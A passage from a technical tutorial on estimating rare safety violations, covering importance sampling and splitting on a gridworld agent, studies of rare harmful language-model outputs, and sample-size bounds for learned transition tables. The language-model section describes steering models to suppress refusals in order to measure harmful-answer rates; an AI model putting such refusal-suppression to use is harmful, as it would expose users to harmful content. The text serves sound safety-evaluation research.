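In a simulator, the analyst can make falls more common on purpose and correct for this afterwards. This technique is importance sampling. Let P(τ) be the probability of an episode τ in the original system and Q(τ) its probability in the altered simulator, and let X(τ) be 1 if the episode contains a violation and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by Q(τ) changes nothing, so

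p = Σ_τ P(τ) · X(τ) = Σ_τ Q(τ) · [P(τ) / Q(τ)] · X(τ)

The right-hand side is an average over episodes from the altered simulator. To estimate it, the analyst draws m episodes from Q, gives each violating episode the weight P(τ)/Q(τ) and each clean episode the weight zero, and divides the sum of the weights by m.

On the grid, she might raise the slip probability from 0.000005 to 0.05 per step, so that about 64% of episodes end in the pit. Here is a sample of five:

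| Episode | Probability in the system | Probability in the altered simulator | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls at step 1 | 0.000005 | 0.0500 | 0.000100 |
| Falls at step 8 | 0.000005 | 0.0349 | 0.000143 |
| Falls at step 15 | 0.000005 | 0.0244 | 0.000205 |
| Clean | 0.9999 | 0.358 | 0 |
| Clean | 0.9999 | 0.358 | 0 |

The average contribution is 0.00009, close to the true 0.0001. Under the normal approximation, a relative error of 10% requires about 270 such episodes, compared with 3.8 million from the unaltered simulator.

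The best possible Q would produce only violating episodes, in the same relative proportions as the original system. Every weight would then equal p, so a single episode would give the exact answer. But constructing this Q requires knowing p, so in practice analysts look for a Q close to the best one.

Making violations as common as possible isn't enough to give a reliable estimate. If the analyst raises the slip probability to 0.5, the agent falls in almost every episode, but nearly always within the first few steps. In the real system a fall at step 20 is as likely as one at step 1, yet the altered simulator produces it about once in a million episodes. A sample of 270 episodes will almost certainly miss it, and the estimate is typically about half the true value. The estimate is still correct on average, because the rare late falls carry huge weights. Reaching a relative error of 10% with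 this slip probability takes about 2 million episodes.

The error is harder to notice if the altered simulator makes some causes of failure more frequent but not others. Suppose the agent's brakes also fail before the walk in 0.09% of episodes, and the agent then rolls into the pit. The total violation probability is about 0.1%. An analyst who has thought only of slips raises the slip probability to 0.05 and leaves the probability of brake failure unchanged. In 78% of samples of 270 episodes, no brake failure occurs, and she gets an estimate near 0.01% with an apparent error of about 10%, although the true value is ten times higher.

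Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage. They also point out that an episode's weight is the product of one ratio per step, so small differences multiply in long episodes. If the original system is 1.1 times as likely as the altered one to take each of 100 steps, the weight is almost 14,000. Analysts can check whether a few large weights dominate the sample, but this check can't detect a kind of violation that the sample doesn't contain.

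The method also requires P(τ)/Q(τ) to be known. If the analyst believes the slip probability is 0.000004 when it is really 0.000005, all her weights are 20% too small, and more episodes won't correct them. On a real floor she may not know the slip probability at all, but she can still alter the agent's policy. The unknown transition probabilities then appear in both P(τ) and Q(τ) and cancel, which leaves only the ratio of the two policies' action probabilities. This helps only if the original policy chooses its actions at random and some of its rare choices lead to violations. Altering the policy also makes the real agent fall more often.

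### Importance splitting

Importance splitting leaves the system's probabilities unchanged and spends more runs on episodes that have already come close to a violation. The analyst picks a score for closeness and a series of levels. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, write the small probability as a product of larger ones:

P(score reaches the last level) = Π_k P(score reaches level k | it reached level k − 1)

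Suppose the agent starts four cells from the pit and has a 10% chance at each stage of drifting one cell closer before time runs out, so that it falls in with probability 10^−4. The analyst runs 1,000 episodes, and 104 of them come within three cells. She saves the simulator's state at those moments, including the number of steps left, and starts 1,000 new runs from saved states picked at random. Of these, 96 come within two cells. Two more rounds of 1,000 runs give 101 and 99 successes. After 4,000 runs in total, her estimate is 0.104 × 0.096 × 0.101 × 0.099, or just under 10^−4. A direct sample of 4,000 episodes would have a 67% chance of containing no falls.

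Splitting needs roughly 55,000 runs to reach a relative error of 10% in this example, if success at each stage doesn't depend on which saved state a run starts from. That is many more than importance sampling needed on the slippery walk, but splitting requires no likelihood ratios. The analyst only needs a simulator that she can stop, copy and restart.

The levels help only with violations that develop gradually. If the agent's brakes can also fail at the start, only the first 1,000 runs can reveal this. There is a 41% chance that none of them contains a brake failure, in which case the estimate is again about ten times too low. Copies also share the history of the run they came from. If only three runs reach a level, all later runs descend from those three, and a thousand copies provide much less evidence than a thousand independent runs. If no run reaches a level, the estimate is zero.

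### Rare outputs of language models

A language model generates text by repeatedly sampling a token from probabilities it calculates, so each output is an episode in which the model is the policy. Someone with access to these probabilities can calculate exactly how likely any output is. This removes the problem of unknown likelihood ratios, at least for the randomness in the model's answers to a fixed prompt.

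Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often a model ranks a particular token highest on random prompts. They used models with one, two and four layers and eight artificial prompt distributions. They selected tokens that rank highest with probability between 10^−9 and 10^−5, which they measured by running 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) prompts. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 model calls. Importance sampling with prompts chosen to favour the token did best, ahead of methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activations.

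Before scoring the methods, however, Wu and Hilton rescaled the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, partly because many estimates were zero. An analyst who doesn't know the true probability can't do this. Parulekar and Liu scored the methods on the same tokens without rescaling. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while the best extrapolation method tended to overestimate. Their own method, which applies splitting to the activations, was less biased, but the extrapolation method scored better when they penalised underestimates heavily. They don't regard their estimates as certificates. Their method samples from a distribution fitted to the activations, and some of the activations it finds may not correspond to any actual prompt.

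Angell and colleagues estimated how often larger models give harmful answers to fixed queries. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful queries when sampled once per query, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when sampled 10,000 times per query. To estimate the probabilities with fewer answers, they altered each model's activations to make refusals less likely and reweighted the results. The altered model could also write only the first part of an answer, with the original model writing the rest. After the switch, the ratio of the original model's token probability to the sampling model's is 1, so the weights don't grow further. On their benchmarks, the estimates matched those from 10,000 direct samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer.

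The comparison is less convincing for the rarest answers. An answer with probability 10^−4 appears on average only once in 10,000 samples, so the reference value is very uncertain. Angell and colleagues also left out queries for which direct sampling found no harmful answer, where a missed kind of harm would be hardest to detect. Some of their estimates are far too small for them to check. For one question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, they estimated the probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 at 5 × 10^−12, and for a reworded version at 1.5 × 10^−3.

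Yang and colleagues tested importance sampling on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2, using more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as low as 10^−9. They trained a copy of the model to make each event more likely and drew samples from the copy. For events in which certain tokens appear, with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−7, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even with training included. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of estimates for events rarer than 10^−7 were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, whereas 128 direct samples without the event show only that its probability is below 2.3%. The factor of 16 was measured on the tested events, and applying it to a new event assumes that the trained copy covers the important ways in which that event can happen.

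Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolated from a small test to predict how risky the riskiest query in a large deployment would be. They measured each test query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. They assumed that −ln Q(n) follows a power law in n, and fitted it to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. For example, if Q(100) is 10^−6 and Q(1,000) is 10^−5, then −ln Q falls by a sixth, from 13.8 to 11.5. Under the power law, it falls by another sixth each time n grows tenfold, so the forecast for Q(100,000) is about 3.4 × 10^−4.

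In their misuse tests, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is easy to calculate but misses other wordings. The power law follows from assuming that the highest values have a Gumbel tail. The forecast also assumes that users send the same kinds of queries as the testers. If attackers change their queries in response to the model, the fitted curve may no longer apply.

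*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also deals with variation between prompts, but estimates the probabilities by successive conditioning, the idea behind splitting. It reports results on severe resource consumption, the rare behaviour, for 10 open-weight and two frontier models. The probabilities are for prompts drawn from a specified reference distribution, so they apply in deployment only to the extent that real prompts resemble that distribution.

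Nazeri and colleagues prove only a lower limit on the probability of harm. For a fixed prompt, they steer the model towards harmful outputs, then add up the probabilities that the unsteered model gives to each distinct harmful output they find. The true probability of harm can't be below this sum, however poor the search was, as long as the classifier labels the outputs correctly. A sum above the permitted rate therefore proves that the model exceeds it, but a small sum may only mean that the search missed most of the harmful outputs. To certify an upper limit of 10^−9 by direct sampling, an analyst still needs about 3 billion outputs with no harmful ones among them.

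## How visit counts bound the error in a transition table

An analyst who counts violations learns about only one policy. She has to run another 738 episodes if a developer retrains the agent, and even the 25-cell grid allows 4^25 policies, about 10^15, that pick one fixed action in each cell. The floor's transition probabilities, however, are the same under every policy. If she knows them, she can calculate the violation probability of any policy without running it.

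She can estimate these probabilities from a log of earlier runs. Let v(s, a) be the visit count of a state-action pair, and let c(s, a, s′) be the number of those visits after which the system moved to s′. The estimated transition table consists of the observed frequencies

P̂(s′ | s, a) = c(s, a, s′) / v(s, a)

Goodall and Belardinelli use this definition in their 2023 paper. It follows the maximum likelihood principle, which picks the probabilities that make the recorded moves most likely. Suppose the log contains 2,048 visits to one cell beside the pit in which the agent tried to move one cell along the edge:

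| Next cell | Count | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|
| One cell ahead | 1,843 | 0.900 |
| Same cell (the wheels spin) | 154 | 0.075 |
| Two cells ahead (the agent slides) | 41 | 0.020 |
| Pit | 10 | 0.005 |

With such a row for every pair, the analyst can run the exact backward calculation or draw simulated episodes, for any policy and any start state. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli use this kind of table in a shield. The shield estimates the transition probabilities from observed data and checks the risk over a finite horizon while the agent runs.

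Checking a new safety property requires no new data either, even if the property depends on the past. The automaton that tracks the past follows a known rule, so the grid model with 775 states still has only 100 distributions to estimate.

In exchange, the amount of data now grows with the size of the system, because every pair needs enough visits.

The error for one pair is usually measured by the total variation distance between the estimated and true distributions. This is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, and it equals the largest difference in the probability of any event. If the true probabilities in the example are 0.89, 0.08, 0.025 and 0.005, the estimates are off by about 0.01, 0.005, 0.005 and 0, so the distance is about 0.01. Let α be the largest distance the analyst accepts. Errors can add up over the steps of an episode, so α must be smaller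 than the precision she wants for the violation probability.

### One probability at a time

Each visit leads to a given next state s′ with an unknown probability, like a toss of a biased coin, so Hoeffding's inequality applies as it did to episodes. After m visits, the estimate of this probability is off by t or more with probability at most 2e^(−2mt²).

Suppose the pair has k possible next states. If every estimate is within t, half the sum of the errors is at most kt/2, so t = 2α/k is small enough. By the union bound, the probability that any of the k estimates misses by more than this is at most 2k · e^(−8mα²/k²). Requiring this to be no more than δ gives

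m ≥ k² · ln(2k/δ) / (8α²)

With k = 4 and α = δ = 0.05, this is 4,061 visits.

Goodall and Belardinelli prove a theorem of this form for one state s and a fixed policy. They require the agent to have picked each action in s at least m times, where

m ≥ (|S|² / α²) · ln(2|A||S|/δ)

and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. On the grid this is about 2.07 million visits per action. The constant is larger than necessary, because their own Hoeffding step would allow half as many visits. They also set aside half of the permitted error for actions that the policy picks with probability below α/(|A||S|), or 0.05% on the grid, which the agent then doesn't have to try at all. This exemption ties the result to one policy, since another policy might pick the neglected action all the time. An analyst who wants to use the table for every policy needs visits to every action.

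Most of the 2.07 million required visits come from treating all 25 cells as possible next states. Goodall and Belardinelli point out that 4 can replace |S| in a gridworld with only 4 possible next states, which reduces their requirement to 41,354 visits. The other 21 cells have a true probability of zero and never occur in the data, so their estimates are exact. The analyst only needs to know that the agent can reach at most 4 cells, not which ones they are.

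### The whole distribution at once

The factor k² arises because the proof allows all k estimates to be wrong by the maximum amount at once, so the precision required of each grows in proportion to k. A better proof uses the other definition of total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. Here an event is a set of next states, such as "the agent stays in its cell or falls into the pit".

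There are 2^k such sets. The empty set and the full set have probabilities 0 and 1 in any table, which leaves 2^k − 2. For each of them, every visit either lands in the set or doesn't, so the one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality says that the observed frequency is too high by α or more with probability at most e^(−2mα²). Frequencies that are too low need no separate treatment, because the frequency of the complementary set is then too high by the same amount. The union bound gives

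P(distance ≥ α) ≤ (2^k − 2) · e^(−2mα²)

and therefore

m ≥ (ln(2^k − 2) + ln(1/δ)) / (2α²)

Since ln(2^k) is about 0.69k, the number of visits needed now grows in proportion to k instead of k². Tsachy Weissman and colleagues proved this inequality in 2003. *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions* (Mardia, Jiao and colleagues, 2018) restates it for the sum of absolute differences, which is twice the total variation distance.

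| Possible next states | Visits, one probability at a time | Visits, whole distribution at once |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 877 | 738 |
| 4 | 4,061 | 1,127 |
| 25 | 215,868 | 4,065 |
| 1,000 | about 530 million | 139,229 |

All rows use α = δ = 0.05. With two possible next states, the requirement is 738 visits, the same number as for counting episodes, because there is only one probability to estimate.

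The 2003 result also has a stronger version for lopsided distributions. If the analyst knows beforehand that the agent reaches the intended cell at least 90% of the time, 821 visits are enough instead of 1,127.

Solving the formula for α gives the limit on the error after m visits. With four next states and 95% confidence, the distance is at most 0.17 after 100 visits, 0.053 after 1,000 and 0.017 after 10,000. The limit is proportional to 1/√m, so halving it takes four times as many visits. The random deviations of individual visits partly cancel, so their sum grows like √m, and dividing it by m leaves 1/√m.

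One can also bound the average distance first and then the deviation from that average. The average is at most √(k/(4m)). Changing the outcome of one visit changes the distance by at most 1/m, so McDiarmid's inequality, a generalisation of Hoeffding's, limits the excess over the average to √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)) with probability at least 1 − δ. *Pure Exploration Bandit Problem with General Reward Functions Depending on Full Distributions* (2021) gives the sum of these two terms as its error bound. This bound requires fewer visits than the bound over all events for 1,000 next states (about 116,000), but more for four next states (about 1,980).

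Both methods need on the order of (k + ln(1/δ))/α² visits. *The Optimal Approximation Factor in Density Estimation* (2019) explains the k/α² part as the proof above does, by noting that this many samples are enough to estimate the probability of every subset. *A short note on learning discrete distributions* (Canonne, 2020) gives simple proofs of these sample sizes, which researchers had treated as folklore.

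A sharper inequality could not reduce the required number of visits by much. If 25 next states are equally likely, the average distance after 1,500 visits is still about 0.05. Guaranteeing a distance of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence must therefore take more than 1,500 visits, and the bound requires 4,065. Mardia and colleagues improve on the 2003 inequality when the number of next states is at least about 0.8 times the number of visits, but the table is poor in that range anyway. With 100 next states and 90 visits, the 2003 inequality guarantees only that the distance is at most 0.63.

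### Covering every state and action

The guarantee for simulated episodes assumes that the table is accurate in every state, so the theorem for one state isn't enough. If the error for each of the 100 pairs on the grid had a 5% chance of exceeding α, five errors would exceed it on average.

The union bound solves this by dividing δ by 100, which gives each pair an error probability of 0.0005 and raises the requirement from 1,127 to 2,048 visits per pair. The requirement less than doubles because δ appears only inside a logarithm. In Goodall and Belardinelli's formula, covering all 25 states replaces ln(4,000) with ln(100,000), which increases the number of visits by 39%.

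Meggendorfer and colleagues multiply the probabilities that each pair's estimate is correct, instead of applying a union bound over the pairs. If the estimates for different pairs are independent, all 100 are correct with probability 0.95 when each is correct with probability 0.95^(1/100). This saves 5 of the 2,048 visits, and they acknowledge that the advantage shrinks as the number of distributions grows.

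They save more samples by not estimating probabilities that are already determined or don't affect the result. An action with only one possible next state needs no data. An action with two possible next states needs only one interval, because the second probability is one minus the first. State-action pairs inside the pit need no data either, since the agent has already violated the property. In their experiments, better intervals and savings from the structure of the model reduced the number of samples by up to two orders of magnitude.

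They also argue against bounding the whole distribution at once, which the reinforcement learning algorithms MBIE and UCRL2 do. One of their objections is that the method scales poorly with the number of next states. Another is that, for two next states, it coincides with Hoeffding's inequality, which is wasteful compared with the Clopper-Pearson interval.

For safety, the difference is greatest in the rare transitions. In the example, 10 of 2,048 visits ended in the pit. The bound on the whole distribution, with α = 0.05, allows a true probability of up to 5.5%. A Clopper-Pearson interval for this transition alone is about 0.1% to 1.4%, even after the analyst divides δ among all 400 transitions on the grid. She can use such intervals in the model instead of single probabilities, which makes it an interval MDP.

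Each pair needs at least 2,048 visits, but an agent doesn't visit all pairs equally often. With a simulator that can start in any state, the analyst can collect exactly 204,800 samples. If she can only restart the agent from its usual start state, the number of steps she needs depends on the rarest pair. A pair that accounts for 0.01% of all steps reaches 2,048 visits after about 20 million steps. With a fixed log, she can't control the visit counts, and the formula for the table divides zero by zero for any pair that never occurs.

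### Transitions that never occur in the data

Suppose an action leads into the pit with probability 1/1,000. The probability that the agent never falls in 1,000 visits is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. In that case, the table contains a zero for this transition. If there is no other way into the pit, the simulated agent never falls, however many episodes the analyst draws.

The bounds above all hold in this case. They limit only the absolute error, and the missing transition contributes 0.001 to it, far below α = 0.05.

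The error in estimating a small probability also doesn't shrink as 1/√m at first. According to *A sharp estimate of the binomial mean absolute deviation with applications*, the average error is roughly linear in p near 0 and in 1 − p near 1, and follows a square-root law elsewhere. When p is below 1/m, the average error of the estimated frequency is 2p(1 − p)^m. For p = 1/1,000, this is 0.0018 after 100 visits and 0.0013 after 400, whereas under the 1/√m law four times as many visits would have halved the error.

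Many rare transitions together can make up a large part of a distribution. If a pair has 1,000 equally likely next states, 1,000 visits miss about 37% of them on average, so the table gives probability zero to outcomes that together occur about 37% of the time. An analyst can estimate this missing probability from the data by taking the share of visits that led to a next state seen exactly once, which is known as the Good-Turing estimate.

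If the analyst knows which next states are possible, she can avoid estimates of zero by using the Laplace estimator, which adds one to every count. If a state-action pair has four possible next states and one of them never occurred in 1,000 visits, that transition gets probability 1/1,004. *Concentration Bounds for Discrete Distribution Estimation in KL Divergence* (2023) proves bounds on this estimator's error in KL divergence, which is infinite when an estimate gives probability zero to something that can happen. But the 1/1,004 comes from the convention of adding one, and it would be the same if the true probability were one in a million. For a guarantee, she should use an upper confidence limit, which is about 0.3% for a single transition by the rule of three and 0.9% if she divides δ among 400 transitions.

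If she doesn't know which next states are possible, she needs a lower limit p_min on the probability of any transition that can occur. Meggendorfer and colleagues describe a test that adds up the lower confidence limits of all next states seen so far. Once the sum exceeds 1 − p_min, there is no room left for another one. (Their text gives the threshold as p_min, but the argument requires 1 − p_min.)

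She can also calculate in advance how many visits make an omission unlikely. With p_min = 1/1,000 and at most 400 transitions on the grid, 8,983 visits to each pair reveal every transition with probability at least 95%. That is more than four times the 2,048 that were enough for α = 0.05. Without a value for p_min, no amount of data rules out a transition that hasn't occurred yet.

### Visit counts that depend on earlier outcomes

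All these derivations assume that the visit count m is fixed in advance, which isn't true of data from a learning agent. Suppose the agent tries an action beside the pit until it first falls, then never tries that action again. If it falls on visit N, the table's estimate of the probability of falling is 1/N. When the true probability is 0.5%, the average of 1/N is about 2.7%, more than five times too high. An analyst who stops collecting data as soon as the table looks safe biases the estimate downward instead.

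Even under a fixed policy, with no learning, the outcomes of an action partly determine how often the agent takes it. For example, an agent whose wheels spin stays in its cell and tries the action again.

We can repair the bound by imagining that each state-action pair has an endless pile of cards, prepared before the first run. Each card names a next state, drawn independently from the pair's true distribution. On the i-th visit to a pair, the system moves to the state on the i-th card in its pile. Runs generated this way have the same probabilities as real ones because the next state in an MDP depends only on the current state and action. The agent's decisions determine how many cards it turns over in each pile, but not what is on them.

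If the next states for each state-action pair are treated as drawn in advance, the first m of them are an independent sample for any fixed m. The analyst can fix m = 2,048 beforehand and fill in each row of the table from the first 2,048 visits to that pair, ignoring later ones. The original guarantee then holds without correction for every pair with at least 2,048 visits, but it doesn't cover pairs with fewer.

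To use all the data, she needs a bound that holds for every possible visit count at once. If the log has a million steps, no pair has more than a million visits, so she can divide each pair's share of δ equally among the counts from 1 to 1,000,000. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound then holds for every pair at every count, including the counts at which the agent stopped. Reaching α = 0.05 takes 4,812 visits per pair instead of 2,048. If there is no limit on the number of steps, she can give each count m a fraction 1/(m(m + 1)) of the pair's share, since these fractions add up to 1. The requirement then becomes 5,493 visits per pair.

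The product rule of Meggendorfer and colleagues needs the same correction. Although the piles are independent, a fall at one pair affects how often the agent reaches the others, so the visit counts are dependent. If each pair's bound covers every count, whether the bound holds depends only on that pair's pile, so the analyst may multiply the probabilities that the bounds hold.

The argument fails if the recorded state omits something that affects the next move. Suppose the agent slips with probability 0.002 on a dry floor and 0.02 on a wet one, and the log doesn't record whether the floor was wet. The estimate then depends on the fraction of visits that were on a wet floor. If 10% were, the estimate approaches 0.0038. A policy that sends the agent out mainly after rain faces a risk up to about five times as high as this estimate, and further visits under the old policy won't reveal it.

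## How transition errors add up over an episode

Suppose every row of an analyst's transition table is within total variation distance α of its true distribution. A simulated episode of 20 steps uses the table 20 times, so small errors in the rows can add up to a larger error in the violation probability.

### The simulation lemma

If every row of the table is within α of the truth, then for any policy and start state, the probability of a violation over n steps calculated from the table is within nα of the true probability. This is a form of the simulation lemma, which Goodall and Belardinelli credit to Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh's 2002 paper *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*.

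The backward recursion of exact model checking gives a short proof. Let x(s, k) be the true probability of reaching an unsafe state within k steps from state s, and let x̂(s, k) be the same probability according to the table. With no steps left, the two are equal. For a safe state with k steps left, subtracting one recursion from the other gives

x(s, k) − x̂(s, k) = Σ_s′ [P_π(s′ | s) − P̂_π(s′ | s)] · x(s′, k − 1) + Σ_s′ P̂_π(s′ | s) · [x(s′, k − 1) − x̂(s′, k − 1)]

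The first sum is the error from using a wrong row once. Since x lies between 0 and 1, its averages under two distributions within α of each other differ by at most α. (If the policy picks actions at random, its row is a mixture of rows that are each within α of the truth, so it is within α too.) The second sum averages the errors with k − 1 steps left. Each step therefore adds at most α, and n steps add at most nα.

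We can get a slightly better limit by imagining the real system and the table running side by side, with the random draws arranged so that the two make the same move as often as possible. At each step they agree with probability at least 1 − α, so they agree on all n steps with probability at least (1 − α)^n. Their violation probabilities can therefore differ by at most 1 − (1 − α)^n, which is never more than nα. This argument also covers policies that depend on earlier steps, because the policy chooses the same action in both runs as long as their histories match.

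The walk along the pit comes close to this limit. Suppose the table lists the chance of falling at each step as 0.0075 instead of the true 0.005. The row is off by 0.0025, so the lemma allows an error of 20 × 0.0025 = 0.05 in the violation probability. The violation probability actually rises by 4.4 percentage points, from 9.5% to 14.0%. If the floor were safe and the table listed a fall probability of 0.0025, the violation probability would rise from 0 to 4.9%, which is exactly 1 − (1 − α)^n, so no proof can give a better limit than this without further information about the rows.

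Errors in opposite directions can cancel. If the fall probability is 0.0025 too high on ten of the steps and 0.0025 too low on the other ten, the table gives 9.5%, which is correct to the first decimal place. The lemma has to cover the case where all errors are in the same direction.

With 2,048 visits to every pair on the grid, each row is within 0.05 of the truth. Over 20 steps, nα is 1, so the lemma does not narrow down the violation probability at all. Even the better limit allows an error of 64 percentage points, so the rows have to be far more accurate than the answer the analyst wants.

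### From visit counts to a guarantee

An analyst who simulates episodes from the table faces two errors. The table differs from the real system, and the frequency of violations in the simulated episodes differs from the table's own violation probability. She can allow ε/2 and an error probability of δ/2 for each. The table then has to satisfy nα ≤ ε/2, so every row must be within

α = ε/(2n)

Putting this into the bound on whole distributions, and sharing δ/2 among all |S||A| pairs, gives the number of visits that every pair needs when an action has at most k possible next states:

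m ≥ (2n²/ε²) · [ln(2^k − 2) + ln(2|S||A|/δ)]

Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of simulated episodes:

N ≥ (2/ε²) · ln(4/δ)

With ε = δ = 0.05, 20 steps and four next cells, this requires about 3.5 million visits to each pair and 3,506 simulated episodes. The simulated episodes take almost no compute. The condition on the table covers every policy and every property with the same time limit.

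Goodall and Belardinelli prove versions of this guarantee in both of their papers, but the constants need correcting. Their 2023 theorem requires only α ≤ ε/n and uses (2/ε²) · ln(2/δ) simulated episodes. The proof allows an error of ε/2 from sampling, which leaves ε/2 for error from the table. They bound the table error by nα/2, but the correct bound is nα. In the walk along the pit, the actual error is 0.044, which exceeds nα/2 = 0.025.

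The proof is wrong because it compares the average distribution of states over the n steps, which gives the probability that the agent is in the pit at a randomly chosen step. That probability is 5.1% on the real floor and 7.5% according to the table, a difference of less than 2.5 percentage points. But the safety property depends on whether the agent has fallen in by the end of the walk, which has a probability of 9.5% on the real floor and 14.0% according to the table. With the 2,952 simulated episodes that the theorem prescribes, the estimate misses the true value by more than 5 percentage points nearly one time in five, although the theorem allows this at most one time in 20.

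In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli compare distributions over whole paths and correctly show that the distance between them grows by at most α per step. But they define this distance as half the sum of absolute differences and then apply their limit to the whole sum, so the table error again comes out half as large as it should be. Under their condition α ≤ ε/n, an exact calculation from the table is still within ε of the truth, but an estimate from simulated episodes can be off by 1.5ε.

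The visit counts in both papers are large enough to make up for this. *RECREG* requires on the order of (n/ε)² · |S| · ln(|A||S|/δ) visits to every pair. The explicit constant in its proof is four times what the half-sum definition needs. Four times as many visits halve the error, so the rows still end up within ε/(2n).

The 2023 formula, (|S|²/α²) · ln(2|A||S|/δ), gives enough visits to estimate every transition probability to within α/|S| of its true value. Half the sum of |S| such errors is at most α/2, which is ε/(2n) when α = ε/n. The theorem covers only a single state, but the formula gives twice as many visits as that needs, which is enough to cover all states at once. With δ = 0.05 on the grid, the probability that any row misses its target is about 0.03%. These bounds assume that the agent has tried every action often enough, including the rarely chosen actions that the theorem exempts.

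### What the guarantee costs on the grid

| Method | Real data needed for ε = δ = 0.05 and 20 steps | Covers |
|---|---|---|
| Counting violations | 738 episodes (at most 14,760 steps) | One policy and one property |
| Table, 2023 formula, 25 next states | 8.3 × 10^8 visits per pair | Every policy and property |
| Table, 2023 formula, 4 next states | 1.7 × 10^7 visits per pair | Every policy and property |
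| Table, whole-distribution bound, 25 next states | 8.2 × 10^6 visits per pair | Every policy and property |
| Table, whole-distribution bound, 4 next states | 3.5 × 10^6 visits per pair | Every policy and property |

Even the table that needs the fewest steps takes 350 million for the 100 pairs, about 24,000 times as many as counting violations for one policy takes. Collecting the data also causes more falls. At a fall probability of 0.005, 3.5 million visits to one pair beside the pit lead to about 17,500 falls, compared with about 70 in the 738 episodes used to count violations.

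On a grid this small, the analyst can use the exact backward calculation instead of simulating episodes. This calculation has no sampling error, so the analyst can allot all of ε and δ to the table. Each row's error can then be as large as ε/n = 0.0025, which reduces the required visits per pair from 3.5 million to about 820,000. Building a table this accurate takes less real data than counting violations if the analyst wants to check more than about 5,600 policies.

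The difference grows with episode length. For a horizon of 200 steps instead of 20, each row has to be ten times as accurate, which takes 100 times as many visits. The number of real episodes needed stays at 738, although each is ten times as long.

The guarantee also requires far more visits than this particular estimate needs. If all 20 steps of the walk use the same row, then by the normal approximation, about 2,500 visits to that row put the calculated violation probability within 5 percentage points of the truth 95% of the time. Most of the gap between 2,500 and 820,000 exists because the bound allows for the variance of a fair coin, which is about fifty times that of a fall with probability 0.005. Most of the rest comes from covering every set of next states in every row.

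Part of the error bound also comes from adding up the worst case for each step. A step has the largest possible variance if it leads with equal probability to a state where a violation is certain and a state where one is impossible. An episode can contain only one such step, because that step settles whether a violation occurs. In general, the steps' average variances add up to the variance of the final outcome, which is at most 1/4. If n steps contribute equally, each contributes at most 1/(4n). With m visits per row, the typical error per step is then about √(1/(4nm)), and the errors over n steps add up to at most √(n/(4m)).

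Setting this equal to ε gives m = n/(4ε²), or 2,000 visits on the grid. A guarantee needs more visits because its bound has larger constants and logarithms. The number grows with n instead of n², but to show this, a proof has to use Bernstein's inequality, which takes the variance into account, instead of Hoeffding's. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) uses inequalities of this kind for the related problem of finding good policies from an estimated table.

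### One policy and one property, chosen in advance

The whole-distribution bound limits the error for every set of next states, but an analyst checking one property of one policy doesn't need that guarantee for every set.

In the proof of the simulation lemma, an error in a row of P̂ affects the result only through the sum of [P − P̂] · x(s′, k − 1) over the next states s′. If the policy and property are fixed before anyone collects the data, each x(s′, k − 1) is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Each visit to a state-action pair leads to some s′ and so produces one of these numbers. Even if the analyst doesn't know them, Hoeffding's inequality limits, with high probability, how far their average over m visits can be from its true mean.

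She needs this average to be within ε/(2n) for each pair and for each number of remaining steps, which makes n|S||A| averages. The union bound, with δ/2 for the table as before, gives

m ≥ (2n²/ε²) · ln(4n|S||A|/δ)

Now |S| appears only inside the logarithm. This doesn't help on the grid, because each action can lead to only four cells. The bound for one policy is 3.8 million visits per pair, slightly more than the 3.5 million that cover every policy. The saving is large when an action can lead to almost any state. In a system with 1,000 states and four actions, where any action can lead to any state, the bound is 5.0 million visits per pair for one policy, compared with 226 million for every policy.

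The analyst can also name a list of M policies and properties in advance, which adds ln M to the logarithm. A list of 1,000 policies raises the number of visits required on the grid from 3.8 million to 6.0 million. Listing all 4^25 policies that pick one fixed action per cell raises it to 14.9 million. The logarithm of 4^25 is 25 · ln 4, which brings back the number of states as a factor.

The list also gets longer when the safety property depends on earlier events, because x then depends on the automaton's state as well as the cell. With 31 memory states, the requirement for one policy is 4.9 million visits per pair. The whole-distribution bound stays at 3.5 million because it depends only on the rows for the floor.

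It is easy to break the condition that the policy be fixed before the data is collected. Suppose two routes along the pit have the same true fall probability, 0.005 per step, but the table gives 0.0025 for one and 0.0075 for the other. An agent trained on the table picks the first route, where the violation probability is 4.9% according to the table but is actually 9.5%. Training on the table tends to select policies whose risk it underestimates, just as deploying the policy with the fewest test violations does. The analyst can test the trained policy on a second log not used in training, or collect enough visits to use the bound that covers every policy.

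The lowest violation probability that any policy can achieve is also a fixed quantity. Its recursion takes the minimum over actions at each step, and the same proof works because the minimum of several numbers changes by no more than the largest change in any of them. The analyst therefore doesn't need the factor |S| to find out whether a sufficiently safe policy exists. The argument doesn't show that the policy that is safest according to the table achieves this value, because that policy depends on the data.

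### Every policy or property at once

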